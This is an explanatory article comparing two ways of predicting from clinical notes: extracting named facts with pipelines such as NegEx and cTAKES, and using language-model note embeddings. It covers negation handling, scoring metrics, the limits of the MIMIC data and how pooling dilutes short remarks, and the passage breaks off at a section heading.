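# Predicting from clinical notes: text embeddings compared with extracted variables on reliability and interpretability

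## What clinical notes contain and how software uses them

Clinical notes are the free text that clinicians write about their patients, such as admission notes, daily progress notes and discharge summaries. The electronic health record stores them alongside structured data, which has fixed fields for items such as laboratory values, drug orders and billing codes. Liu, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, cite an estimate that unstructured material, including notes, makes up as much as 80% of the record. Notes are often the only record of a patient's symptoms and social circumstances.

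Hospitals and researchers want to use clinical notes to find every patient with a given disease, for example, or to estimate who will be back in hospital within a month. A statistical model needs numbers or categories, and there are two main ways of getting them from prose. Software can extract named facts, such as "ejection fraction: 20%", and calculate with those. Or a language model can turn the whole text into a note embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers whose individual entries have no assigned meaning. The choice affects how accurate the predictions are and whether they remain accurate in another hospital, and it determines what a doctor who doubts a prediction can examine.

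### A short note and its difficulties

An invented note contains most of what makes the job hard:

> 68M w/ CHF, EF 20%. Denies chest pain. Mother had breast cancer. ?PE, started heparin, CT neg. EtOH: quit 2015. Lives alone, not managing at home.

Written out in full, the note describes a 68-year-old man with congestive heart failure. His ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, is 20%; in a healthy heart it is more than half. He has no chest pain. The clinician suspected a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and started heparin, which hinders clotting. A CT scan then showed no embolism. The man gave up alcohol in 2015. He lives alone and is not coping.

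Eight of the note's 26 words are abbreviations or shorthand. That is dense, but abbreviations are common in clinical notes. *Diagnosis decoded* (Frings, Rust and colleagues, 2025) found them in 92% of the diagnosis sections of 436 German discharge summaries, where they made up 14.5% of the words. Many are ambiguous. "PE" can also stand for physical examination or pleural effusion, and only the heparin and the scan make its meaning clear here. Doctors also misread abbreviations. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a Sydney study in which up to 47% of general practitioners misinterpreted common hospital abbreviations, even when they could see the surrounding text.

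A program that counts words will find "chest pain" in a note that says "denies chest pain", and "breast cancer" in the record of a man whose mother had it. Clinical language processing therefore gives each finding an assertion status: present, denied, uncertain, past, or about someone else. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, uses seven such labels and points out that OMOP, a widely used format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of its main table of conditions, so a patient who denied chest pain looks the same there as one who was never asked. The family-history mistake is easy to miss. Stinard's own test set began as automatically generated questions and answers about real hospital records, and a later check found eight items whose reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

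The embolism is harder because its status changes within one line. The question mark marks a suspicion, the heparin looks like confirmation, and "CT neg" overrides both. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether large language models preserve this kind of wording when they summarise hospital documents for a colleague or rewrite them for patients. Without an explicit instruction to keep hedged statements hedged, three smaller models preserved the original degree of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the hedged statements into definite ones. The instruction reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These figures are approximate because a rule-based program produced the reference labels, and two reviewers judged only 82% of a sample correct. Rewriting a document is also a different task from filling in a field that has "ruled out" among its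 options. Still, the drift towards certainty is worrying for a line like "?PE", where it could turn a suspicion into a diagnosis.

"EtOH: quit 2015" means the man stopped drinking alcohol in 2015. Recording him as a drinker would be false, and recording him as a non-drinker would omit a history that may matter to his heart and liver. The last remark, "not managing at home", has no corresponding standard field, laboratory value or drug order, but a clinician planning his discharge would probably want to know it first.

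These items differ a good deal in difficulty. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions of a clinical registry into six kinds, from medication flags, which need little judgement, to the timing of events. Large language models working from unprocessed records were far less accurate than human abstractors, and their accuracy fell steadily as the questions grew more ambiguous. Two of the paper's four authors work for a company, Carta Healthcare. "Started heparin" would be among the easy items on this scale, and exactly when the embolism was ruled out would be among the hard ones.

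### From the note to a decision

An extraction pipeline, a chain of steps built from rules, trained taggers or both, turns the note into named variables. An embedding model turns it into a vector. Between them lies a newer arrangement in which a large language model fills in named variables under written instructions. From the invented note they would produce something like this:

| Arrangement | Output |
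|---|---|
| Extraction pipeline | heart failure: present; ejection fraction: 20%; chest pain: denied; breast cancer: mother; pulmonary embolism: ruled out; heparin: started; alcohol: past, until 2015 |
| Note embedding | 0.21, −1.07, 0.44, … (768 numbers; these three are made up) |
| Variables filled in by a large language model | the pipeline's list, plus an answer to anything else the instructions ask for, such as "copes at home: no" |

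The pipeline's row shows the ideal case. If its rules handled the question mark poorly, the pipeline would record "pulmonary embolism: present", and it leaves out the social remark unless somebody wrote a rule for it. The embedding includes the social remark because the model computes it from all the words, but nobody can identify the entry that holds it. An embedding length of 768 is common. The dementia study *Unsupervised Deep Learning of Electronic Health Records to Characterize Heterogeneity* cut notes into pieces of up to 1,024 characters, ran them through the Clinical BERT model, which gives every word fragment its own 768 numbers, and averaged those into one vector per note.

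Another statistical model then usually makes the prediction from the variables or the vector. For an end-to-end model, developers instead train the language model to predict from the raw note, with no named variables in between.

### Phenotyping and prognosis

Phenotyping means deciding from the record whether a patient has or has had a given condition. Prognosis means predicting an event that has not yet happened when the software processes the note. Deciding whether the invented patient has heart failure is phenotyping, and his note contains the answer. Predicting whether he will return to hospital within 30 days is prognosis, and even a perfect reader of the note would get such predictions wrong for some patients.

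Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022), in *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models*, describe a prognostic model as taking its inputs from an observation window that ends at the moment of prediction and forecasting an outcome within a horizon that starts afterwards. Phenotyping does not need this separation. *Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records* pooled every note from 7 days before an operation to 90 days after it, which is sensible for identifying who had an infection. Using the same notes to predict, on the day of surgery, who will develop an infection would be leakage, because some of them report the infection.

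The evidence on notes differs accordingly, and it also differs between prognostic outcomes. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020) found that notes improved predictions of readmission but not of death in hospital, once the model had a good set of structured variables. An earlier study had found notes useful for predicting death, partly because the model it compared them with had so little structured information. Outside hospital, *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes* found that text predicted better than structured data on one of four prognostic tasks. So a method that finds heart failure patients almost perfectly may be no better than others at predicting which of them will die. Of the 145 prediction problems that Seinen and colleagues reviewed, 74 had results for only one set of inputs, which can't show whether the text helped.

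### How researchers score predictions

Suppose 1,000 patients have notes and 100 of them have heart failure. Software flags 120 patients, 80 of whom have it. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 80/100, or 0.80. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is 80/120, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or 0.73.

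Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. The software in the example wrongly flagged 40 of 900 patients without heart failure. If only 10 of 1,000 patients had heart failure, the software would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 44 at the same error rates, and positive predictive value would drop to 8/52, or 0.15.

Many models output a score, and the user chooses the cut-off. AUROC is the chance that such a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six pairs of one death and one survivor, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

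The C-index does the same for survival times, where follow-up often ends before the event occurs. Patient A dies at 2 months and B at 8, C leaves the study alive at 5 months, and D is alive at 12. Only four pairs are comparable: A with each of the others, and B with D. Nobody knows whether C outlived B, and neither C nor D is known to have died. If the model ranks the patients B, A, D, C from highest to lowest risk, it orders three of the four pairs correctly, for a C-index of 0.75.

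Neither measure depends on the size of the predicted risks. Halving every score in the AUROC example would still give 0.83. Calibration compares predicted risks with observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should have the event. If 40 do, the model is badly calibrated, however well it ranks patients. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the actual risk, but published work still relies mainly on ranking measures. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, looked at 84 intensive-care models that researchers had tested at a second hospital. All but two of the studies reported an AUROC, while 45 reported a positive predictive value.

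### Reliable, interpretable, checkable

A reliable system gives right answers and keeps giving them when the wording, the hospital or the software version changes. When it does fail, somebody can notice. The last condition is easy to forget. If a hospital redesigns its note template and a pipeline stops finding ejection fractions, an empty column appears. An embedding model still returns its 768 numbers, and a plausible risk follows from them. (Pipelines can fail quietly too, of course. A wrong "present" looks just like a correct one.)

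A system is interpretable to the extent that a person can tell what its prediction is based on. *What's in a Note?*, by Boag, Doss and colleagues, says that doctors care about the information behind a decision as well as the decision. Its experiments also show that readable inputs don't guarantee an interpretable prediction. A model using plain lists of words predicted patients' gender from "man", "he" and "wife", which anyone can follow. But the most predictive words for short stays in intensive care included "ml", "pt" and "to", which explain almost nothing even when taken together.

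An output is checkable if a clinician who has the note can confirm or refute it, which is a narrower requirement than being interpretable. "Pulmonary embolism: present" is interpretable, and a clinician who sees "CT neg" in the note can quickly refute it. A predicted 30% risk of readmission can't be checked on the day it is made, even if it comes from a simple formula, though the facts used in the formula can be. A model may also be very reliable without giving a clinician anything to check.

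### MIMIC, and the trouble with one hospital

Much of the research uses MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can get it free after completing a course and signing an agreement. MIMIC supplied data for 47 of the 145 prediction problems in the review by Seinen and colleagues, and for 60% of the 572 intensive-care studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues collected.

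MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012 and includes nursing and physician notes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which covers emergency and intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. The successor's text collection, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports but no other kinds of note. *ClinicalMamba* (2024), which presents a language model for clinical text, uses MIMIC-III for that reason. A discharge summary is also awkward to use for prognosis because it isn't available until the stay is over.

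To protect privacy, the MIMIC-IV team deleted the Social History section from every discharge summary, judging its contents mostly "irrelevant for medical care". That section typically contains remarks such as "EtOH: quit 2015" and "Lives alone". Supporters of embeddings value them partly for picking up remarks that nobody thought to list as variables. MIMIC-IV is a poor dataset for testing this because many such remarks have been removed.

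Results from these data also generalize poorly because patients and notes differ between settings. Intensive-care patients are much sicker than others. In MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive-care admissions ended in death in hospital, compared with 2.1% of all admissions, and positive predictive value falls as the outcome becomes rarer. Notes also differ in length. *Weakly supervised temporal model for prediction of breast cancer distant recurrence* reports an average of 443 words per note in MIMIC-III and 123 in a breast-cancer collection from Stanford.

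Most direct measurements of the loss in performance at a new hospital come from models that use structured data. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at a new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half the studies. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026), Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues moved models between MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden. AUROC for predicting death dropped by roughly 0.06 to 0.11, and simpler models held up better than complex ones. There was far less evidence for prognosis from text, as only 2 of the 126 studies that Seinen and colleagues reviewed tested on outside data.

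A large language model that does well on MIMIC notes may already have been trained on them, or on work derived from them. MIMIC-III has been available to researchers since 2015, and *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that the developers of models such as GPT-5 do not disclose their training data.

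## The case for extracting named facts first

Extracting named facts discards most of a note's wording but produces a list that anyone can compare with the original. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the list is, and the invented note shows where the mistakes come from.

### From text to concept codes

Many pipelines begin by finding the note's sections. *Clinical Concept Extraction* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a review of 228 studies of extraction systems, gives the example of a "Family History" heading with cardiovascular disease, diabetes and hypertension listed beneath it. Only the heading shows that these are relatives' diseases, so a program that loses track of it attributes all three diseases to the patient. Without the invented note's only label, "EtOH:", "quit 2015" could just as well refer to smoking.

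The program then splits the text into sentences, and the sentences into tokens, which are the words, numbers and symbols that later steps work on. It should split "68M" into an age and a sex, and "?PE" into a question mark and an abbreviation. Finding the ends of sentences is hard because clinicians also put full stops in abbreviations and often leave them out at the ends of lines. A mistake here causes others later. If the program misses the full stop after "chest pain", it puts "denies" in the same sentence as the mother's breast cancer and may record the cancer as denied.

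The next step is to look up the note's terms in a dictionary. cTAKES, an open-source system from the Mayo Clinic, takes its dictionary from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the US National Library of Medicine's merger of more than a hundred medical vocabularies. The UMLS gives each meaning one concept code, however people word it. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "infarction of heart" all share the code C0027051, as *Identification of missing concepts in biomedical terminologies using sequence-based formal concept analysis* explains. By default, cTAKES compares each sentence with two of these vocabularies, SNOMED CT for clinical terms and RxNorm for drugs. *Natural language processing for automated annotation of medication mentions* describes a setting that keeps only the most specific match, so that "colon cancer" doesn't also produce "colon" and "cancer". In the invented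 note, the lookup should find heart failure, chest pain, breast cancer and heparin.

"PE" is harder to handle because it can have several codes. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* gives the example of "cold", which the UMLS links to low temperature, the common cold, a sensation of cold, chronic obstructive lung disease and a homeopathic remedy. A dictionary lookup can't determine which meaning applies. A builder might add a rule that "PE" means embolism when an anticoagulant or a CT scan is mentioned nearby, and physical examination when it starts a line.

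Extracting "EF 20%" instead requires a search pattern that finds "EF" or "ejection fraction" followed within a few tokens by a number and a percent sign. The pattern works on this note but goes wrong on "EF improved from 20% to 45%" unless someone has written it to handle that wording too.

The measured accuracy of extraction depends partly on which codes the evaluators accept. Reátegui and Ratté (2018), in *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, found that cTAKES had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a positive predictive value of 0.89 for diseases in a public set of notes on obesity. They got those scores by grouping related codes under each disease, and performance was worse with a single code per disease.

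### Present, denied or somebody else's

Once chest pain has a code, the pipeline still has to record that the patient denied it. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, which does this without analysing grammar. It searches the sentence for trigger phrases such as "no" and "without", and marks a finding as absent if at most five tokens separate it from the trigger. Some triggers, such as "ruled out", often come after the finding. NegEx also has a list of phrases that only resemble denials, such as "gram-negative", which describes bacteria, and "not ruled out", which leaves a disease possible.

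The stretch of text that a trigger affects is its scope, and five tokens is a crude scope. The paper illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." Only four tokens lie between "no" and "sinus tachycardia", so NegEx would mark this fast heart rhythm as absent even though the doctor had recorded it.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to findings that are historical, hypothetical or about another person. *ContextD* explains that a trigger's scope in ConText runs to the end of the sentence unless a terminator ends it sooner. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists," where "but" is a terminator, so the negation does not apply to pneumonia. In the invented note, "mother" is a trigger that assigns the breast cancer to someone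 other than the patient.

The embolism is harder to extract correctly. The 2001 version of NegEx removed all punctuation before matching, which would turn "?PE" into "PE" and lose the uncertainty. The current NegEx can return "possible" as well as "negated", so a builder can preserve the uncertainty by keeping the question mark and listing it as a trigger. The builder must also handle "CT neg". Adding "neg" as a trigger that works backwards correctly rules out the embolism. But if drugs are among the terms it applies to, it also negates "heparin", and the record wrongly shows that the man never received it. Making "started" a terminator would not help, because the scope would then include heparin and stop before the embolism. The right fix is to apply "neg" only to diseases and add a rule that "ruled out" overrides "possible".

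For the 2001 test, three physicians judged 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries. NegEx identified 77.8% of the findings they called absent, and it was right about 84.5% of those it marked absent. An older program, with six trigger phrases and a scope that always ran to the end of the sentence, identified 88.3% but was right about only 68.4% of those it marked absent. The paper's headline specificity of 94.5% for NegEx is somewhat inflated because half the sentences contained no trigger, so NegEx could not wrongly mark anything in them absent. On the other half, specificity was 82.5%.

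The last step combines mentions into variables for each patient, who may have dozens of notes. The pipeline's designers have to decide, for example, whether one mention of heart failure is enough or whether it must appear on two different days, and whether to use the latest ejection fraction or the lowest. These are clinical decisions, and because the pipeline's rules are written down, a cardiologist can review them and object.

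### Taggers that learn from examples

A dictionary finds only the wordings listed in it. The alternative is a trained tagger for named entity recognition (NER). Annotators mark every disease, test and treatment in a few hundred notes, and a model learns from these to mark them in new notes. It tags each token B if it begins a name, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any name. "Mother had breast cancer" becomes O, O, B-problem, I-problem. The B tag keeps adjacent names separate. *ClinER 2.0* (Boag, Szolovits and colleagues, 2018) uses three types of name and therefore seven tags, a B and an I for each type and one O.

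A model that chose each tag separately could produce invalid sequences, such as I-treatment straight after B-problem. Earlier taggers avoided this with a conditional random field, which scores the whole sequence of tags together and learns which tags tend to follow others. Its inputs were hand-designed features: the word, its last two letters, its part of speech and its UMLS entry. Later taggers gave the conditional random field the output of a recurrent neural network that processes the sentence in both directions. The network in *ClinER 2.0* also processes words letter by letter, to cope with misspellings like "cholorolesteral". On a widely used set of discharge summaries from a 2010 competition, it had an F1 of 0.838, against 0.795 for the hand-designed features, counting only names with exactly the right type and boundaries.

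Fine-tuned language models then did better. Their builders take a model that has learned to predict words in a very large body of text and train it further on the annotated notes. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain one advantage in *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings*. Older word vectors gave "cold" the same numbers whether it meant an illness or a temperature, while these models compute new numbers for each occurrence. On the 2010 data, the best older vectors from general text scored 84.1. Training those vectors on MIMIC notes raised the score only to 85.1, and switching to a large language model without clinical text raised it only to 85.5, but using the language model and the MIMIC notes together raised it to 90.3.

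The gap between that 90.3 and the 83.8 of *ClinER 2.0* overstates the progress, because Si and colleagues had 349 notes to train on, while the *ClinER* team had only 169 after the organisers withdrew some of the data. *Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Word Embedding* (Zhu, Paschalidis and Tahmasebi, 2018) reports 88.6 with the smaller set from a vote of ten models, and an average of 86.8 for a single model.

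Such a tagger contains a language model whose internal vectors are as unreadable as any note embedding, but it belongs in an extraction pipeline because it outputs a list of phrases, labelled by type, that a person can find in the text. The phrases have no codes yet, so "CHF" and "heart failure" remain different strings until another step maps them to the same concept. Liu and colleagues cite a cancer registry whose extracted tumour sites still had to be sorted into 70 categories.

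### Why builders accept the loss

The best argument for extracting named facts first is that each step can be checked separately against correct answers. Clinicians can mark the mentions of heart failure in 200 notes, and the hospital can score the dictionary against those marks alone. It can then score the assertion step on mentions known to be correct. When a patient's record is wrong, someone can trace the mistake to the step that caused it.

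In its test, NegEx missed several denials of bleeding and seizures, mostly because the team had put "no further", "without further" and "without any further" on the list of phrases that only resemble denials. Whether they belong on the trigger list instead depends on what a study is measuring. "No further bleeding" means that the patient did bleed and has stopped. The physicians who judged the sentences were asked about the current visit, so they counted the bleeding as absent. A researcher counting complications of surgery would want it counted as present. With a pipeline, researchers can discuss that choice and change it by editing one line.

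Fu and colleagues describe how experts usually refine extraction rules. They check the false positives, often caused by a relative's disease or a missed denial, then the false negatives, mostly caused by missing keywords, and repeat this until the results are acceptable. Rules need fewer annotated notes than a trained model does. In the decade to 2019, rules alone accounted for 51% of the systems built on hospitals' own records and 35% of those built for research competitions, while deep learning accounted for 6% and 15%. Perhaps this is because hospitals have to pay clinicians to annotate notes, whereas competition organisers supply notes already annotated.

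Experts also decide which wordings count, which takes knowledge of the field. *Meniscus Tear Morphology and Patient Demographics as Predictors of Treatment* (2026) collected from 1,000 radiology reports the ways radiologists describe torn knee cartilage, gave the resulting vocabulary to cTAKES, and checked 100 classified reports by hand.

The drawback is that such decisions may not carry over to other hospitals. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, ran the NegEx rules for detecting denied findings unchanged on four sets of notes. F1 was 95.3% on the NegEx developers' own published test set and 62.3% on radiology and breast cancer notes from two other institutions. The lower figure is rough because the test part of those notes had only 48 denied findings, but scores on the other two sets were also clearly lower, at 82.1% and 71.3%. Part of the trouble was that annotators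 disagreed on what counts as a denial. One project marked "afebrile" as a denial of fever and the other three did not. A classifier trained on notes from the same source raised the 62.3% to 93.5%, so each new hospital should expect to do some tuning.

### Pipelines in use

Extraction suits clinical registries, which track patients with a particular disease or operation, because they need named variables. Liu and colleagues found only 15 studies of software that fills registries from clinical text. Five used rules, four used text classification (one label for a whole document), three used NER, and one each used a general inference model, a commercial text-mining tool and a generative language model. Five of the systems were in use in working registries, and four of those contained handwritten rules.

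The median F1 was 81.2%, with a range of 45.5% to 94.9%. The rule-based systems were usually right about what they found, but they missed a good deal. One for multiple sclerosis had an average positive predictive value of 92% and a sensitivity of 66%, and one for spine surgery had 92% and 72%. Human abstractors also make errors, with accuracy between 72% and 95% depending on the task.

Eleven of the 15 studies had no external validation. Of the other four, two tested on later notes from the same source, one on public benchmark data, and only one on notes from other places as well as other times. That study, on cardiac surgery, reported the lowest F1 of all. Its task may have been harder, but one study isn't enough to tell. The case for pipelines depends on their being testable, but on this evidence their builders have rarely done the most important test, external validation.

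*INSIGHT Model* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system for finding patients with transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a fatal disease in which protein deposits build up in the heart muscle. Drugs can slow it, but diagnosis often comes years after the first symptoms. The team had records of 100,290 heart failure patients at Baylor Scott & White, a Texas health system, and 1,108 of them had a diagnosis code for this type of amyloidosis.

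Clinicians first annotated 500 patients' records for diseases, symptoms, heart-scan findings and denials. The team fine-tuned a language model, Clinical ModernBERT, to tag the same things, let it tag the remaining notes, corrected its output and trained it again. Accuracy was about 94%. The system then kept only the tagged findings and denials. Because the input was a list of names, the team could remove those that would give the answer away, such as "amyloid" and the pyrophosphate scan that doctors use to look for the disease. INSIGHT then used Clinical ModernBERT to embed the remaining lists of extracted facts, rather than the full notes, and a small neural network estimated each patient's risk from these embeddings.

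It found 77.5% of the patients with the code, with a specificity of 94.7% and a reported positive predictive value of 19.9%. These figures are consistent only if about 1.7% of the test patients had the code. In the whole cohort 1.1% did, and at that rate about 14% of flags would be correct instead of 20%. Either rate would be useful for a disease that doctors so often miss. Some of the flags counted as false may be undiagnosed cases, since the code records a doctor's suspicion and not a confirmed diagnosis.

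The vectors are harder to justify. The team also tried gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Its AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.924, and it found 92% of the patients with the code at a slightly lower positive predictive value, 17.1%. The results come from one health system and have not been externally validated, and AstraZeneca funded the work. The most influential inputs were at least recognisable. The top one was carpal tunnel syndrome, which often appears five to ten years before the diagnosis.

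### How small errors add up

A pipeline can be mediocre overall even if each step is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline finds 90% of the mentions of a condition, judges the status of 95% correctly and maps 92% to the right code. If the errors are independent, the pipeline gets 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 79% of the facts right. The figure could be as high as 90% if the steps fail on the same phrases, and it is 77% if no phrase causes more than one step to fail.

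The pipeline is more likely to extract a condition when several separately worded notes mention it. The chance of extracting it at least once is 79% with one note, just over 95% with two (1 − 0.21²), and 99% with three. But clinicians often copy yesterday's note into today's. The pipeline makes the same mistake on every copy of a sentence, so with three copies the chance is still 79%.

Repetition also produces false findings. Suppose a patient without a condition has ten notes that mention it, all as a denial or a family history, and the pipeline misreads 2% of such mentions as "present". If one mention is enough to set the variable, the patient has an 18% chance of being wrongly recorded as having the condition (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Requiring two mentions lowers this to under 2%, though a single misread sentence copied into a later note would still set the variable.

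Errors in an extracted variable weaken its association with the outcome it is used to predict. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a condition that triples the risk of death, from 10% to 30%. The extracted variable for this condition has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, which most people would call good.

| Variable | Patients with the condition | Patients without it | Deaths | Risk of death |
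|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 800 | 180 | 240 + 18 = 258 | 258 / 980 = 26.3% |
| No | 200 | 8,820 | 60 + 882 = 942 | 942 / 9,020 = 10.4% |

The true risk ratio is 3.0, but the observed ratio is 26.3 / 10.4, or about 2.5. Most of the drop comes from the 180 patients wrongly flagged as having the condition. Perfect specificity would raise the ratio to 2.9, while perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 2.7. At 1% prevalence, the same variable would reduce the ratio from 3.0 to about 1.6. So a registry of a rare disease needs very few false alarms, even if that means missing some patients.

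Supporters of extraction can use this example too, because a team that has checked a sample of charts knows the 80% and 98% figures and can work backwards to the 3.0. A note embedding has no error rate for heart failure until someone trains a classifier on it to detect the condition. The correction assumes that mistakes are equally common among patients who die and patients who live, which is doubtful because sicker patients have more notes, giving the pipeline more chances to find their conditions.

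### What nobody thought to list

The main objection to extraction is that even with better rules, a pipeline discards everything nobody thought to list, such as "Lives alone, not managing at home" in the invented note. INSIGHT would also have discarded that remark unless the annotators had counted it as a finding.

The usual reply is that the list of variables can grow. A team can add a variable for living alone, defined by a handful of phrases, and run it over ten years of old notes without changing any other variable. Lists have already grown in this direction. One system in the registry review extracted 44 items for a COVID-19 database, including social circumstances. "Not managing at home" is harder to add than "lives alone" because clinicians describe it in many ways, such as writing that the daughter does everything or that the kitchen was a mess. Fixed phrases work poorly with such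 variety. A trained tagger works better once somebody has annotated enough examples, and a large language model may need only a written instruction.

This reply works only if somebody suspects the fact matters. If nobody does, nobody defines a variable for it, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing. Clinicians can look for missed facts by reading the full notes of patients whose outcomes the model got badly wrong. This takes time and works best for facts that stand out in a single note. Clinicians would probably miss a weak signal spread over thousands of notes in unremarkable wording.

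## The case for letting a language model read the whole note

If patients described as "not managing at home" return to hospital more often, a language model can learn this from past notes and patient outcomes, even if nobody suspected the link. How well it learns depends on how much information from such a short remark is kept when the whole note is converted into one vector.

### How a note becomes a vector

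The software first splits the note into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The vocabulary is fixed, typically at 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, so common words get their own token and rarer strings get several. "EtOH", for example, may become "et" and "oh". Misspellings are split the same way, so even they get some representation.

Each token starts out as a learned vector, often of 768 numbers, to which the software adds a vector for the token's position in the text. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, then updates these vectors in a series of layers by a calculation called attention. From each token's current vector it computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

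attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose "PE" in the invented note scores 2 against "neg", 1 against "heparin" and 0 against "breast". If these were the only tokens, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "PE" would come mostly from "neg". After a dozen layers, the vector for "PE" differs from the one it would have in "PE: lungs clear". The network can therefore pick up the meaning of the abbreviation and the effect of the scan without handwritten rules, although it may get either wrong.

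Pretraining sets the network's parameters and requires no annotation. The software hides some of the tokens in a large collection of text, often 15%, and adjusts the parameters until the network fills the gaps well. Filling the gap in "Denies chest ___" takes some knowledge of how clinicians write.

The transformer returns one vector per token, but the prediction needs one per note. Mean pooling averages them:

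v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

where hᵢ is the final vector of token i and n is the number of tokens. The other common method is to put an artificial classification token in front of the text and keep only its final vector, which attention has computed from all the others. A classifier then turns the note's vector into a probability. The simplest one multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total x to 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A total of −0.85 gives a risk of 30%.

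### How much a short remark counts

Suppose a note has 4,096 tokens and one remark, slightly longer than "Lives alone, not managing at home," takes up 12 of them. With mean pooling, the remark's own vectors make up 12/4,096, or 0.3%, of the note's vector. The rest comes from medication lists, laboratory values and text the clinician copied from the day before.

Context partly makes up for this, because attention lets the remark influence the vectors of other tokens. The vectors for "daughter" and "discharge" may be different in the note of a man who can't cope at home. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the remark determines 1% of each of the other 4,084 vectors. Its total share is then (12 + 40.84)/4,096, or 1.3%, more than four times its direct weight. The classifier can also put heavy weights on the numbers that the remark changes most. Whether this is enough to detect the remark depends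 on how much those numbers vary between notes for unrelated reasons.

However, attention doesn't reach across chunks. BERT, a Google transformer that most older clinical models build on, accepts at most 512 tokens, so a 4,096-token note has to be split into eight chunks. With the same 1%, the remark influences only the 500 other tokens in its own chunk, and its share falls to (12 + 5)/4,096, or 0.4%.

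Some developers average the chunks' vectors, and some simply cut off the note after 512 tokens. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, computed a separate readmission risk for each chunk and combined the risks:

P = (Pmax + Pmean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Pmax and Pmean are the highest and the average risk across the n chunks, and c is a constant set to 2. If four chunks have risks of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the patient's risk is (0.8 + 0.3 × 2)/3, or 0.47. The formula includes the maximum because most chunks contain nothing relevant to readmission, and a plain average would hide the one that does. But the more chunks there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by accident, so the formula gives the average more weight as the record grows. With one chunk at 0.8 and nineteen at 0.1, the risk is only 0.20. The formula worked 3–8% better than averaging alone.

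### Frozen embeddings and fine-tuned models

People use the word "embedding" for two set-ups that perform differently. With frozen embeddings, developers leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a classifier on top, which may have fewer than a thousand weights. They compute each note's vector once and can reuse it for any number of tasks. In a fine-tuned, end-to-end model, they train the whole network's millions of parameters on the outcome, so the vector comes to emphasise whatever predicts that outcome. This takes more computing and many more labelled notes.

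Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own model and also tested frozen vectors of 1,024 numbers from an older network called ELMo. The frozen vectors did so much worse that the team left the results out of the paper. They suggested this may be because a fixed-length vector, computed without regard to the task, can't hold everything a classifier needs from a long clinical text.

Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*. They predicted which of 442 patients in MIMIC-III would develop an abnormal shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure), and 87 did. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.66 with frozen embeddings from GatorTron, a clinical language model, and 0.52 or 0.56 with embeddings from a fine-tuned GatorTron, depending on the training objective. The comparison was uneven, because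 the classifiers for the fine-tuned version could use only the 30% of the data not already used for fine-tuning. Still, 87 cases are very few for retraining a large network, and fine-tuning may well have hurt performance. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, came from a logistic regression on Word2Vec and Doc2Vec vectors, a much older and smaller kind of embedding.

### ClinicalBERT on intensive-care notes

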